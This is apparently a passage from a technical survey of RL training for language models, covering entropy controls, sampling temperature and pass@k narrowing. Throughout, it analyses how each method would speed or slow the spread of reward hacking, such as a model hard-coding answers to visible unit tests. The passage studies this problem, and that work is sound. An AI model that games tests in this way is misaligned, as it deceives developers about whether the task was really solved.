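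Random rewards have no first-order effect on entropy, so explaining the rise in entropy without clipping requires a second-order analysis. According to the paper's analysis, whether entropy rises or falls depends on how skewed the policy already is. For a choice between two options, unclipped random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it if the probability is higher.

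Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs, and the paper estimates that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This small correction can still steer entropy because it falls on unlikely tokens, and changes in their probabilities affect variety most. Removing clipping entirely is risky. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained without it went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

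The upper clipping limit slows a rare exploit's increase in probability after a rollout using it has passed the check. The lower limit matters when an attempt at the exploit fails, for instance because the hard-coded list contains a wrong number. It keeps the opening tokens of that attempt more probable than they would otherwise be, so the model is more likely to try the exploit again.

### Adding an entropy bonus

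An entropy bonus is the oldest of these controls and the simplest to write down. The trainer adds policy entropy to the objective:

$$J_{\text{total}}(\theta)=J(\theta)+\alpha H(\pi_\theta)$$

The coefficient α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* used 0.001 in its comparison runs with an entropy bonus, and the OPEFO experiments used 0.01.

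At any one position, the bonus raises entropy by pushing the logit of each token *a* by −π(*a*)[log π(*a*) + *H*]. For the three opening tokens of the grid program, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the pushes are −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15. This moves probability from the column-counting method to the slower algorithm and the remembered answers, whether or not any of them has earned a reward.

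An entropy bonus therefore mainly changes what the model samples in later batches and leaves the advantage of a passing response unchanged. It also works against any response that comes to dominate, so it should make an exploit appear in the rollouts sooner but keep it from taking over completely as easily.

A useful value of α is hard to find. If α is too small, the bonus cannot stop the early collapse, and afterwards it becomes even weaker. Once the three probabilities have reached 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the push on the leading token has shrunk from −0.31 to −0.09, and it approaches zero as that token's probability approaches 1.

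If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, and the change can be abrupt. As a toy example, suppose that at some position one token is right and the other 150,000 in the vocabulary are wrong, and that choosing the right one raises the advantage by 1. The policy that maximises advantage plus bonus gives each token a probability proportional to exp(*A*/α). At α = 0.05 the right token gets 99.97%. At α = 0.1 it gets 13%, and the wrong tokens together get 87%, although each one is very unlikely.

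The critical value also differs between positions. If the right token raises the advantage by only 0.1, the same transition happens between α = 0.005 and α = 0.01. Many tokens in a long response hardly affect whether it passes, so almost nothing opposes the bonus there. The same is true of prompts where every rollout earns the same reward, because the advantages are zero but the bonus still applies.

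In the OPEFO paper, an entropy bonus of 0.01 held entropy up at first, but after about 400 steps entropy grew uncontrollably and responses became much longer. The model's best checkpoint still averaged 47.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5% for plain GRPO's best checkpoint. Its pass@32 on AIME 2024 was lower, at 50.1% against 59.8%, so the extra entropy had not produced more correct solutions. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, an entropy bonus lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.4% to 21.6%.

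An adaptive coefficient is one way to avoid the problem. Jin and colleagues, for example, applied a bonus only when entropy fell below its initial value.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues took a more selective approach, based on their finding that a tiny share of high-covariance tokens accounts for much of the collapse. Their two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, intervene only on such tokens. For each token *i* in the batch, the trainer computes

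$$c_i=\big(\log\pi(o_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The score is high for likely tokens in successful responses and for unlikely tokens in failed ones, which are the two kinds of update that lower entropy.

Clip-Cov randomly picks a small fraction of the batch's tokens from those whose scores lie in a chosen range, and sets their gradients to zero. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores and penalises the model for moving away from the policy that sampled them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* used a KL coefficient of 1.0 for this penalty in its comparison runs. That is far larger than the usual 0.001 to 0.04 for a penalty on all tokens, but it applies to very few tokens.

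Verma's search-tool model suffered entropy collapse at step 30. Clip-Cov solved the problem after attempts to raise entropy across all tokens had failed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a fraction of 0.0002 and a score range of 1 to 5, so Clip-Cov would remove the gradients of 200 tokens in a batch of a million. Entropy oscillated at first, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, while accuracy improved on questions that need a single search step.

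At low entropy, Clip-Cov with a range of 1 to 5 mostly keeps unlikely tokens in failed responses from becoming even less likely. A token's log-probability cannot be greater than zero, so it can exceed the batch average by at most the average surprise. If that average is 0.25, as at the start of training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even a certain token would need an advantage of 4 to reach a score of 1, and a single success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of only 3.87. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a failed response with an advantage of −0.58 scores about 2.5. At the higher entropy of Verma's run, likely tokens in successful responses could also fall within the range.

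The effect on exploits is again an inference. While an exploit is rare, the unlikely tokens that set it apart get a negative score when it passes, so Clip-Cov does not clip them and the trainer reinforces them in full. Some failed attempts at the exploit are also not suppressed. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov directly weaken particular updates, and they keep unlikely openings available for later sampling, whether those openings are honest or exploits.

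Selective methods can also break down. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000, and it never recovered. Its responses ran up to the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around this time, most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. When nearly every rollout fails, a control that only removes gradients cannot restore a learning signal. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

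### Balancing entropy flow with OPEFO

OPEFO, published in 2026, extends the selective idea to all tokens. It is designed for training with one update per batch, where clip-higher cannot work. For each sampled token *a* with advantage *A*, the trainer estimates how the update will change entropy at that position:

$$\Delta H_t\approx-\eta\,A\,\big(1-\pi(a)\big)^2\big(\log\pi(a)+H\big)$$

The formula comes from Hao and colleagues and is only moderately accurate for individual tokens. The trainer sorts the tokens by the sign of the estimate and adds up the increases, *U*, and the decreases, *D*. It then computes a balancing coefficient

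$$\lambda=\frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

and multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. Suppose the increases in a batch sum to 4 units and the decreases to 6. Then λ is 0.2, the increases grow to 4.8 units and the decreases shrink to 4.8, so the estimated net change is zero. The trainer recomputes λ for every batch, and the method takes only a few extra lines of code.

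OPEFO directly changes how strongly the trainer reinforces a response, depending on how common the response is. In the example, the opening token of a rare exploit that has passed the tests would get an update 20% stronger than usual. Once the exploit has become the typical response, its updates lower entropy and would be 20% weaker than usual. An exploit might therefore spread faster at first but displace the last honest solutions more slowly. The same would be true of a rare honest solution as it replaced other responses.

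The paper compared OPEFO with most of the other controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | Pass@32, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.01 | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Clip-higher | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

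OPEFO also kept entropy more stable than the other methods. The accuracy figures are not fully reliable, because the experimenters selected each method's best checkpoint by its average on the same benchmarks. Most pass@32 differences amount to about one AIME problem. On AIME 2024, the entropy-bonus model had a lower pass@16 than pass@8. Additional samples cannot make a success less likely, so these estimates contain several points of noise.

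Making one update per batch instead of eight raised GRPO's accuracy as much as clip-higher did, although entropy collapsed in both GRPO runs. The learning rate was also higher with one update, so the number of updates may not be the only cause. Clip-higher had a slightly lower pass@32 than plain GRPO, whereas Park and colleagues found that removing the upper clipping limit raised it. A looser upper limit evidently preserves entropy more reliably than it preserves the variety of correct solutions.

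The paper's explanation for OPEFO's advantage is less convincing than the result. The average λ over training was only about 0.001, so a typical update changed by about 0.1%. That fits poorly with the paper's description of a severe imbalance between the two flows. Fixing λ at 0.001 gave 49.8%, no better than the 50.1% in the main results for the same training without balancing. If the mechanism works as described, the benefit must come from batches where λ is far from its average.

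### Penalising distance from the starting model

A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point rather than controlling entropy directly. This preserves the model's fluency, general abilities, and original spread over different solutions.

The effect on the spread can be calculated. With a reward *R*(*y*) for each response *y* and an exact penalty with coefficient β, the best attainable policy is

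$$\pi^{*}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. In the earlier example with three answers, two of which were correct, GRPO without a penalty shifted the ratio between the correct answers from 2:1 to about 4:1, whereas the optimum with a KL penalty keeps it at 2:1. An exploit that starts out a hundred times rarer than the honest solutions would remain a hundred times rarer among the responses that pass.

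This protection depends on honest solutions being present. If an exploit is the only response that passes, the penalty barely restrains it. In GRPO's version, the derivative of the penalty with respect to a token's log-probability is β(1 − π_ref/π_θ), which approaches β as the token becomes much more likely than in the reference model. With β = 0.04, the penalty therefore contributes a gradient of at most 0.04 against such a token, while the reward term contributes a gradient equal to the advantage in its favor. The advantage of a passing response drops below 0.04 only when more than 99.8% of the group passes. The penalty is weaker still at DeepSeek's value of 0.001.

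Real training can also favour the exploit more than the ideal optimum does, because a hard-coded answer to a visible test passes every time. On a hard problem, the model cannot predict which of its honest attempts will pass, so training cannot raise the probability of only the successful ones.

A KL penalty thus offsets part of the reinforcement of a response that has moved far from the reference, and also keeps the starting model's alternatives in later rollouts. Those alternatives may include exploits, but only about as often as the starting model produced them.

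Many recipes nevertheless omit the penalty. The *DAPO* team argued for omitting it because long reasoning takes a model far from its starting point. Hübotter and colleagues left it out because their model had to do well only on its target tasks, so it did not need to stay close to the original. Omitting the penalty also avoids running a second model over every rollout. Some developers keep it for long runs. According to Park and colleagues, ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, combines clip-higher with a KL penalty to stabilise entropy.

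## Sampling temperature for training rollouts

Clipping limits, entropy bonuses and KL penalties change what the model samples only after they have changed its weights. A higher sampling temperature makes the very next batch of rollouts more varied. If a token *a* has logit *z*(*a*) and probability π(*a*) at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the sampler draws it with probability

$$q_T(a)=\frac{e^{z(a)/T}}{\sum_v e^{z(v)/T}}=\frac{\pi(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_v \pi(v)^{1/T}}$$

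*Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the entropy of this distribution never falls as *T* rises. The proof covers a single draw from fixed weights, so it does not predict how entropy will change over training, where temperature has much less influence.

### Rare tokens and long responses

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position in a program, and the less likely one begins an exploit. Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds between the two tokens to the power 1/*T*. If the exploit's token has a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1, its probability changes with temperature as follows.

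| Temperature | Probability of the exploit's token | Average number of rollouts until it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.00018 | 5,600 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.0032 | 320 |

At 0.7, the fixed temperature of the *SimHack* runs, the probability would be about 0.00005. In the earlier grid example, where the exploit's first token had a probability of 0.10, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 only doubled that probability. Here the same change multiplies the probability by about 20, so temperature matters most for outputs the model rarely produces.

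A higher temperature also makes mistakes more frequent. Suppose that at temperature 1 every token in a response carries a 0.0001 chance of being a derailing one, such as a wrong variable name that breaks the program. At 1.2 that chance is about 0.00046, and it accumulates with length:

| Response length | Still on track at 1.0 | Still on track at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 tokens | 90% | 63% |
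| 5,000 tokens | 61% | 10% |

The two-token assumption probably understates the damage, because a real vocabulary has many unlikely tokens and a higher temperature raises the probability of each. If 10,000 tokens share the 0.0001 probability equally, their combined probability at temperature 1.2 is about 0.002, and only 12% of 1,000-token responses avoid them all. However, a model that reasons at length can correct a mistake later in its response.

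These calculations suggest that a higher temperature favours exploits that need one unusual choice and little else. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 makes an exploit about 3.1 times more frequent if it needs the token with probability 0.001 followed by 50 routine tokens, such as a list of remembered answers. If 1,000 tokens of correct code must follow the unusual choice, the exploit becomes only 2.2 times more frequent, and at about 3,150 tokens there is no gain. The same change makes a 1,000-token honest solution that the model already favours about 30% rarer. This is an inference from the sampling formula, not an experimental result.

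If fewer honest solutions passed, every passing response, including exploits, would also get a larger advantage. For example, the advantage rises from 0.33 to 0.77 when the share of a group that passes drops from 90% to 63%.

Some samplers exclude the least likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. In the two-token example, the more likely token would be the only one in that set, so the exploit could not appear even at a temperature of 1.2.

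### When sampling and the update use different temperatures

GRPO's update uses the probability of each sampled token, so the trainer must compute that probability at some temperature. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (Pan, 2026) reports that the open-source training library verl uses the sampling temperature by default. Training then improves the policy as sampled at that temperature, and the model can behave differently at another. For example, if an exploit's first token has a single alternative, lowering the temperature from 1.2 to 0.6 changes a 30% probability to about 16% and a 70% probability to about 84%. Hacking rates measured at different temperatures are therefore hard to compare.

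A trainer can also sample at one temperature and compute the update at 1. At a sampling temperature of 1.2, the rare token in the example appears 3.2 times as often as the untempered model would produce it. Without a correction, it also receives 3.2 times as much reinforcement on average. The usual correction multiplies each token's update by an importance weight:

$$w(a)=\frac{\pi(a)}{q_T(a)}$$

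The weight here is 0.32, which cancels the oversampling. The exploit should still turn up sooner, because the weight applies only after the sampler has drawn the token. The extra draws should not make it spread faster, although its advantage still depends on how many other responses in the hotter group passed.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes the weights of rare tokens large. At a temperature of 0.8, the example token has a weight of 5.6. Trainers commonly truncate such weights so that a few tokens cannot dominate an update. With the cap of 2 that Pan used, the token would get only about 36% of its proper reinforcement. A lower temperature should therefore delay the discovery of a rare exploit and also slow its early spread.

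The correction works only if the sampler records the probabilities it used. vLLM, the sampling program in Pan's experiments, by default records probabilities from before the temperature is applied, so the weights are wrong whenever the temperature is not 1.

Mismatch also has sources other than temperature. Yao, Liu and colleagues showed that the separate programs developers use for sampling and training assign different probabilities to the same tokens, so nominally on-policy training is slightly off-policy. Many large systems also sample with older weights to save time.

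Pan tested how sampling temperature affects training when the sampler uses old model weights. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with truncated importance weights, and updated the sampler only every 192 steps. At a sampling temperature of 1, accuracy reached about 81% and then collapsed by step 190 in all three runs, which ended between 47% and 61%. At 0.8, with the update still computed at 1, three otherwise matching runs stayed stable and ended at about 85%. Pan's explanation is that sampling at a lower temperature produces responses that already have high probability under the model, and that these probabilities drift more slowly during training.

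Lowering the sampling temperature made no difference to final accuracy when the sampler was refreshed every 96 steps, and it did not prevent collapse when the sampler was refreshed every 288 steps. It also failed without importance weights. Pan contrasts these results with on-policy training by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, which was unstable at a temperature of 0.6 and slower but stable at 1.2. So a temperature that works for a fresh sampler may be too high for a stale one.

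### Comparisons of fixed temperatures

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) compared three sampling temperatures during training on mathematics problems. The training started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and made one update per batch.

| Training temperature | Entropy at the start | Entropy later | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
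|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | – | 62.0% | 48.4% | 43.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | below 0.2 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 45.6% |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 47.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 45.7% |

The entropy in the table is temperature-adjusted, so it describes the distribution after the sampler has divided the logits by the temperature. Liu and colleagues think the run at temperature 0.6 explored too little. At 1.0, early rewards were 3–4% lower than at 0.85, and they conjecture that this pushed the model towards safer, more predictable responses.

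One rule of thumb, based on several trials, is to choose the temperature that keeps temperature-adjusted entropy near 0.3. An entropy target carries over between models more easily than a temperature target, because the same temperature produces very different amounts of variety from one model to another. The evidence for 0.3 is modest. Runs at temperatures of 0.85 and 1.0 were practically tied on AIME 2025, and the entropy of the best run drifted from 0.26 to 0.38.

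Two more papers provide comparisons. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
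| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.7% | – | 28.9% | 29.4% | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | – | 38.5% | 39.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | – | 42.0% | – | 41.6% | 42.6% |

A temperature of 0.6 had the lowest average accuracy in every comparison that included it. Above about 0.85, no temperature is consistently best, and the differences are small enough that another training run could change the order. A developer concerned only with accuracy therefore has some freedom to choose between 0.85 and 1.2. None of these comparisons counted exploits, but in the two-token example, the frequency of the exploit's token changes by a factor of about ten across that range.

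### Why a higher temperature does not stop entropy collapse

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SCOPE-RL* that raising the sampling temperature did little to prevent entropy collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO at several temperatures, and policy entropy fell steadily at all of them.

To find out why, they added 64 extra responses to each batch of 4,096. These were either all successes or all failures, sampled at either a high or a low temperature.

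| Extra responses | Hot sampler | Cold sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | Entropy rises | Entropy falls faster |
| Failures | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises, but reward collapses |

The high-temperature results fit Hao and colleagues' rule for individual tokens, since sampling at a higher temperature draws more unlikely tokens. An ordinary high-temperature batch contains both successes and failures, whose effects work against each other.

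Wang and colleagues used this asymmetry to build a controller, SCOPE-RL. The ordinary rollouts stay at temperature 1. The trainer also samples about 64 successful responses per batch at a temperature that depends on current policy entropy *H* and a target *H*₀:

$$T=1+H_0-H,\quad\text{limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2}$$

If the target entropy is 0.5 and the current entropy is 0.35, the sampler draws the extra responses at a temperature of 1.15. If entropy rises above the target, the temperature drops below 1 and the extra successes push entropy down again.

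The method depends on leaving the temperature mismatch uncorrected. The extra responses are sampled at higher or lower temperatures, but the trainer treats them as if they were sampled at temperature 1. When Wang and colleagues added importance weights, entropy declined again, which would be expected if the weights cancel the oversampling of unlikely tokens.

SCOPE-RL averaged 54.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. With the extra successful responses kept but their temperature fixed at 1, the average was 51.3% and entropy collapsed to 0.018. Entropy also collapsed when the extra responses included failures. An entropy target of 0.5 worked best, but targets of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0 still gave between 53.0% and 53.5%, so the exact level seems to matter less than avoiding collapse. These were single runs, though three runs per method on a Llama model also favoured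 SCOPE-RL over GRPO.

The *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* run at a temperature of 0.85 is a partial counterexample, because its entropy rose without any such controller. That run made one update per batch, while the *SCOPE-RL* settings imply four, and Jin and colleagues found that repeated updates make entropy fall further. The starting models also differed, and Liu and colleagues measured entropy after applying the temperature. Raising the temperature may therefore sometimes prevent collapse, but it does not do so reliably.

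The extra responses in SCOPE-RL could help exploits spread. The trainer reinforces every extra response that passes the check, and when entropy is low it samples them at a high temperature, which makes unusual choices more likely. It reinforces them even on prompts where all the ordinary rollouts pass and GRPO would supply no learning signal. A hard-coded program would therefore get some reinforcement even when it scored no higher than the other rollouts. The extra responses make up less than 2% of the batch, so the effect may be small, and Wang and colleagues did not test for it.

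### Varying the temperature within a response

Because heat is most costly over long stretches of text, Yang and colleagues proposed using it only at the start. In their method, exploratory annealed decoding, the temperature for the *t*-th token is

$$T_t=\max\{1+T_{\max}-e^{t/d},\ T_{\min}\}$$

The starting temperature *T*max is 1.2, and *T*min is 0.1 for the smaller models. The decay rate *d* starts at 25 and grows by 5 with each training step, because responses tend to get longer. According to the formula, the temperature at the start of training stays above 1 for about 5 tokens and reaches 0.1 after 19. At step 100, it stays above 1 for about 96 tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 390. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues set *T*min to 0.8 because very low temperatures could produce plausible but wrong solutions.

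They justify the schedule by claiming that a model's uncertainty about the next token declines, on average, as the response grows. Their theoretical argument is weak because, although conditional entropy cannot increase along a stationary sequence, a written solution need not be stationary, and a new decision late in the solution can raise uncertainty again. Their experiments support the claim better. Average entropy declined with position in a Llama model's responses, and majority voting gave better answers when alternative continuations started early than when they started late.

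Zhou and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models and found that annealing the temperature gave a higher pass@16 than fixing it at 0.6, 1.0 or 1.2. The advantage shrank when they increased the number of rollouts per prompt to 16. Annealing barely improved average accuracy over a fixed temperature of 1.2. Both methods scored 29.4% with the smaller Qwen3 model, and annealing scored 39.7% against 39.6% with the larger one.

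The effect of annealing on exploit discovery should depend mostly on where in the rollout the unusual choice occurs. If a program starts with a list of remembered answers, the high initial temperature makes that start more likely, and the lower temperature afterward does little to disrupt it. Honest programs also avoid most of the errors that high temperature causes. But a model may first reason at length and decide to hard-code the answers only after its algorithm has failed. By then the temperature could be 0.1, at which a token with a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1 is almost never sampled. An annealed schedule could therefore speed up the discovery of one exploit and block another on the same task.

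Zhou and colleagues let the model set its own temperature during sampling. Before each token, a small network uses the model's internal state to determine whether to change the temperature, and training rewards these choices by the outcome of the whole response. This raised average accuracy to 30.5% and 40.9% on the two Qwen3 models. Dang and colleagues instead learn one temperature per training step, favouring temperatures at which the successful rollouts would have been more likely and the failed ones less likely. The temperature settled near 1.3 after a warm-up at 1.0, then gradually fell. Their method scored 44.5%, against 42.6% for the best fixed temperature.

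Both methods learn from the same check, which an exploit passes without a correct solution. If sampling at a high temperature produced an exploit that passed the check and contained many unlikely tokens, the method of Dang and colleagues would count it as evidence for a high temperature. As the exploit became common, its tokens would no longer be unlikely, and that evidence would weaken.

In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample some rollouts for each prompt at a low temperature and some at a high one, and use the difference in average reward to estimate the gain from extra exploration. Only the high-temperature rollouts update the model, with extra weight on tokens at positions where the two temperatures give the most different distributions. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a pass@16 of 62.1%, compared with 55.1% with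 GRPO.

In the grid problem, the model reaches a position of this kind when it chooses between a column-counting algorithm and a list of remembered answers. If the list passed the tests, TGRL would probably reinforce the list's first token more strongly than the routine tokens after it, whereas GRPO gives every token the same advantage. The measured gain from exploration would also look genuine, because the high-temperature rollouts would have earned more reward than the low-temperature ones.

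## Pass@k narrowing and exploration bonuses

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while shrinking the range of problems it can solve at all. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses passes the check. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Evaluators don't know *p*, so they sample *n* responses, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* that pass, and calculate

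$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* responses that contain no success. With one success in 16 samples, pass@8 is 0.5, because half of all sets of eight include the successful response. Putting 1/16 into the simpler formula gives 0.40, and estimates from that formula are too low on average.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time.

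| Attempts (*k*) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The trained model is nine times as likely to succeed on a first attempt, but the untrained model overtakes it at 14 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise attributes falling pass@k to training that makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others.

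It is less obvious why the second problem should get worse. The model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every rollout fails, so the damage must come from updates on other problems, which change the same weights. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found evidence of this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They compared the answers that Llama and Qwen models gave during training with an equal number from the same models before training. On problems they had not yet solved in training, the models gave fewer distinct answers during training than before it.

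### Base models that overtake trained ones

The debate about narrowing began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128.

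They also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses at *k* = 256 are small next to the gains at *k* = 1, but they grow steadily. On AIME 2024, another trained model solved 19 problems, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. From such comparisons, Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not give it new ones. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did raise pass@k at every *k*.

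A base model with hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On grade-school mathematics, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

Low entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty should ideally preserve the starting model's spread over solutions.

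Yue and colleagues trusted pass@k more for code because a program is unlikely to pass all its unit tests by guesswork. But a program can also pass the visible tests by hard-coding their answers. Under a weak check like the one in *SimHack*, pass@k would count such a program as a solution, so a rise in pass@k could mean that the model had found new exploits.

### Longer training and the two-stage account

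The ProRL paper, which introduced a recipe for prolonged training, replied that earlier runs had stopped before new abilities could develop. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both sides are partly right, because the boundary shrinks and expands at different stages of training. The argument rests on the policy-gradient rule behind entropy collapse, which changes a token's logit in proportion to both its probability and its advantage over the average. Suppose a model can open its solution in three ways. Its usual method has a probability of 0.60 and passes 60% of the time, a poor method has a probability of 0.399 and passes 10% of the time, and a rare method has a probability of 0.001 and always passes. With a learning rate of 1, the usual method's logit rises by 0.12 and the rare method's by only 0.0006. The model exploits its usual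 method, and the rare one falls further behind even though it always passes.

Once the usual method reaches a probability of 0.999, the average pass rate is just over 60%. The usual method now passes slightly less often than average, so its logit falls by about 0.0004 while the rare method's rises by the same amount. Yao and colleagues call this the exploration stage, in which prolonged training can expand what the model solves. The changes are tiny at first, and with 16 rollouts per prompt the rare method would appear in only about one group in 60.

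The second stage requires the rare method to pass more often than the common one. If both always passed, every advantage would be zero and nothing would change. The rule also applies however a method passes, so the rare method could be an exploit. A hard-coded program that passes every time would slowly displace an honest method that passes 60% of the time. This is an inference from the rule; Yao and colleagues did not study exploits.

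### The 2026 results

A newer reply accepts that pass@k falls but disputes what the fall means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the value of a small increase in *p*:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{pass@}k}{\partial p}=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For large *k*, this is close to zero unless *p* is tiny. A problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated *p* of 1/8 and a pass@256 of almost 1. More training on it can barely improve pass@256, but still concentrates the model on the solutions it already samples most often. The true *p* may be lower than 1/8, but the conclusion mostly holds, since even a *p* of 0.01 gives a pass@256 of 92%.

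Their training run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits this account. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also found that the trained model solved some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of the newly solved problems could be luck, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

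Chen and colleagues provide stronger support with an experiment that updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Plain GRPO can't learn from these problems because it scores each response relative to its group, and all the responses have the same reward. Their objective instead gives every failure a score of −1, so the updates move probability away from failed responses.

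According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses occur on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. In the paper's simplified model, training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence against RL creating new abilities. Yang compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they were trained from, and split each change in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before the token budget runs out, and "reliability" is being right once finished. "Reach" is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight attempts.

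With budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the changes. Where the starting model had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these wins held up after more sampling or after reading the derivation. The models included ProRL v2, whose entire gain on physics at its own training budget came from finishing.

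Failing eight attempts is a lenient criterion for calling a problem out of reach, so such small numbers are strong evidence against the idea that these models learned to solve many new problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the models' internals. It found that training changes the distribution of final outputs but leaves the internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

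As of late 2026, there is good evidence that ordinary RLVR recipes often narrow the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts, and that most of their gain comes from better use of existing abilities. Some of the results below are exceptions to this narrowing. Researchers don't yet know whether it is a limit of RLVR itself or a side effect of how developers run it. All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so we can infer little from it about much larger training runs.

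### Entropy-shaped advantages

If training narrows a model because it reinforces only what passes, a developer can add a payment for variety. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add one to the advantage of each token:

$$A'_t=A_t+\min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

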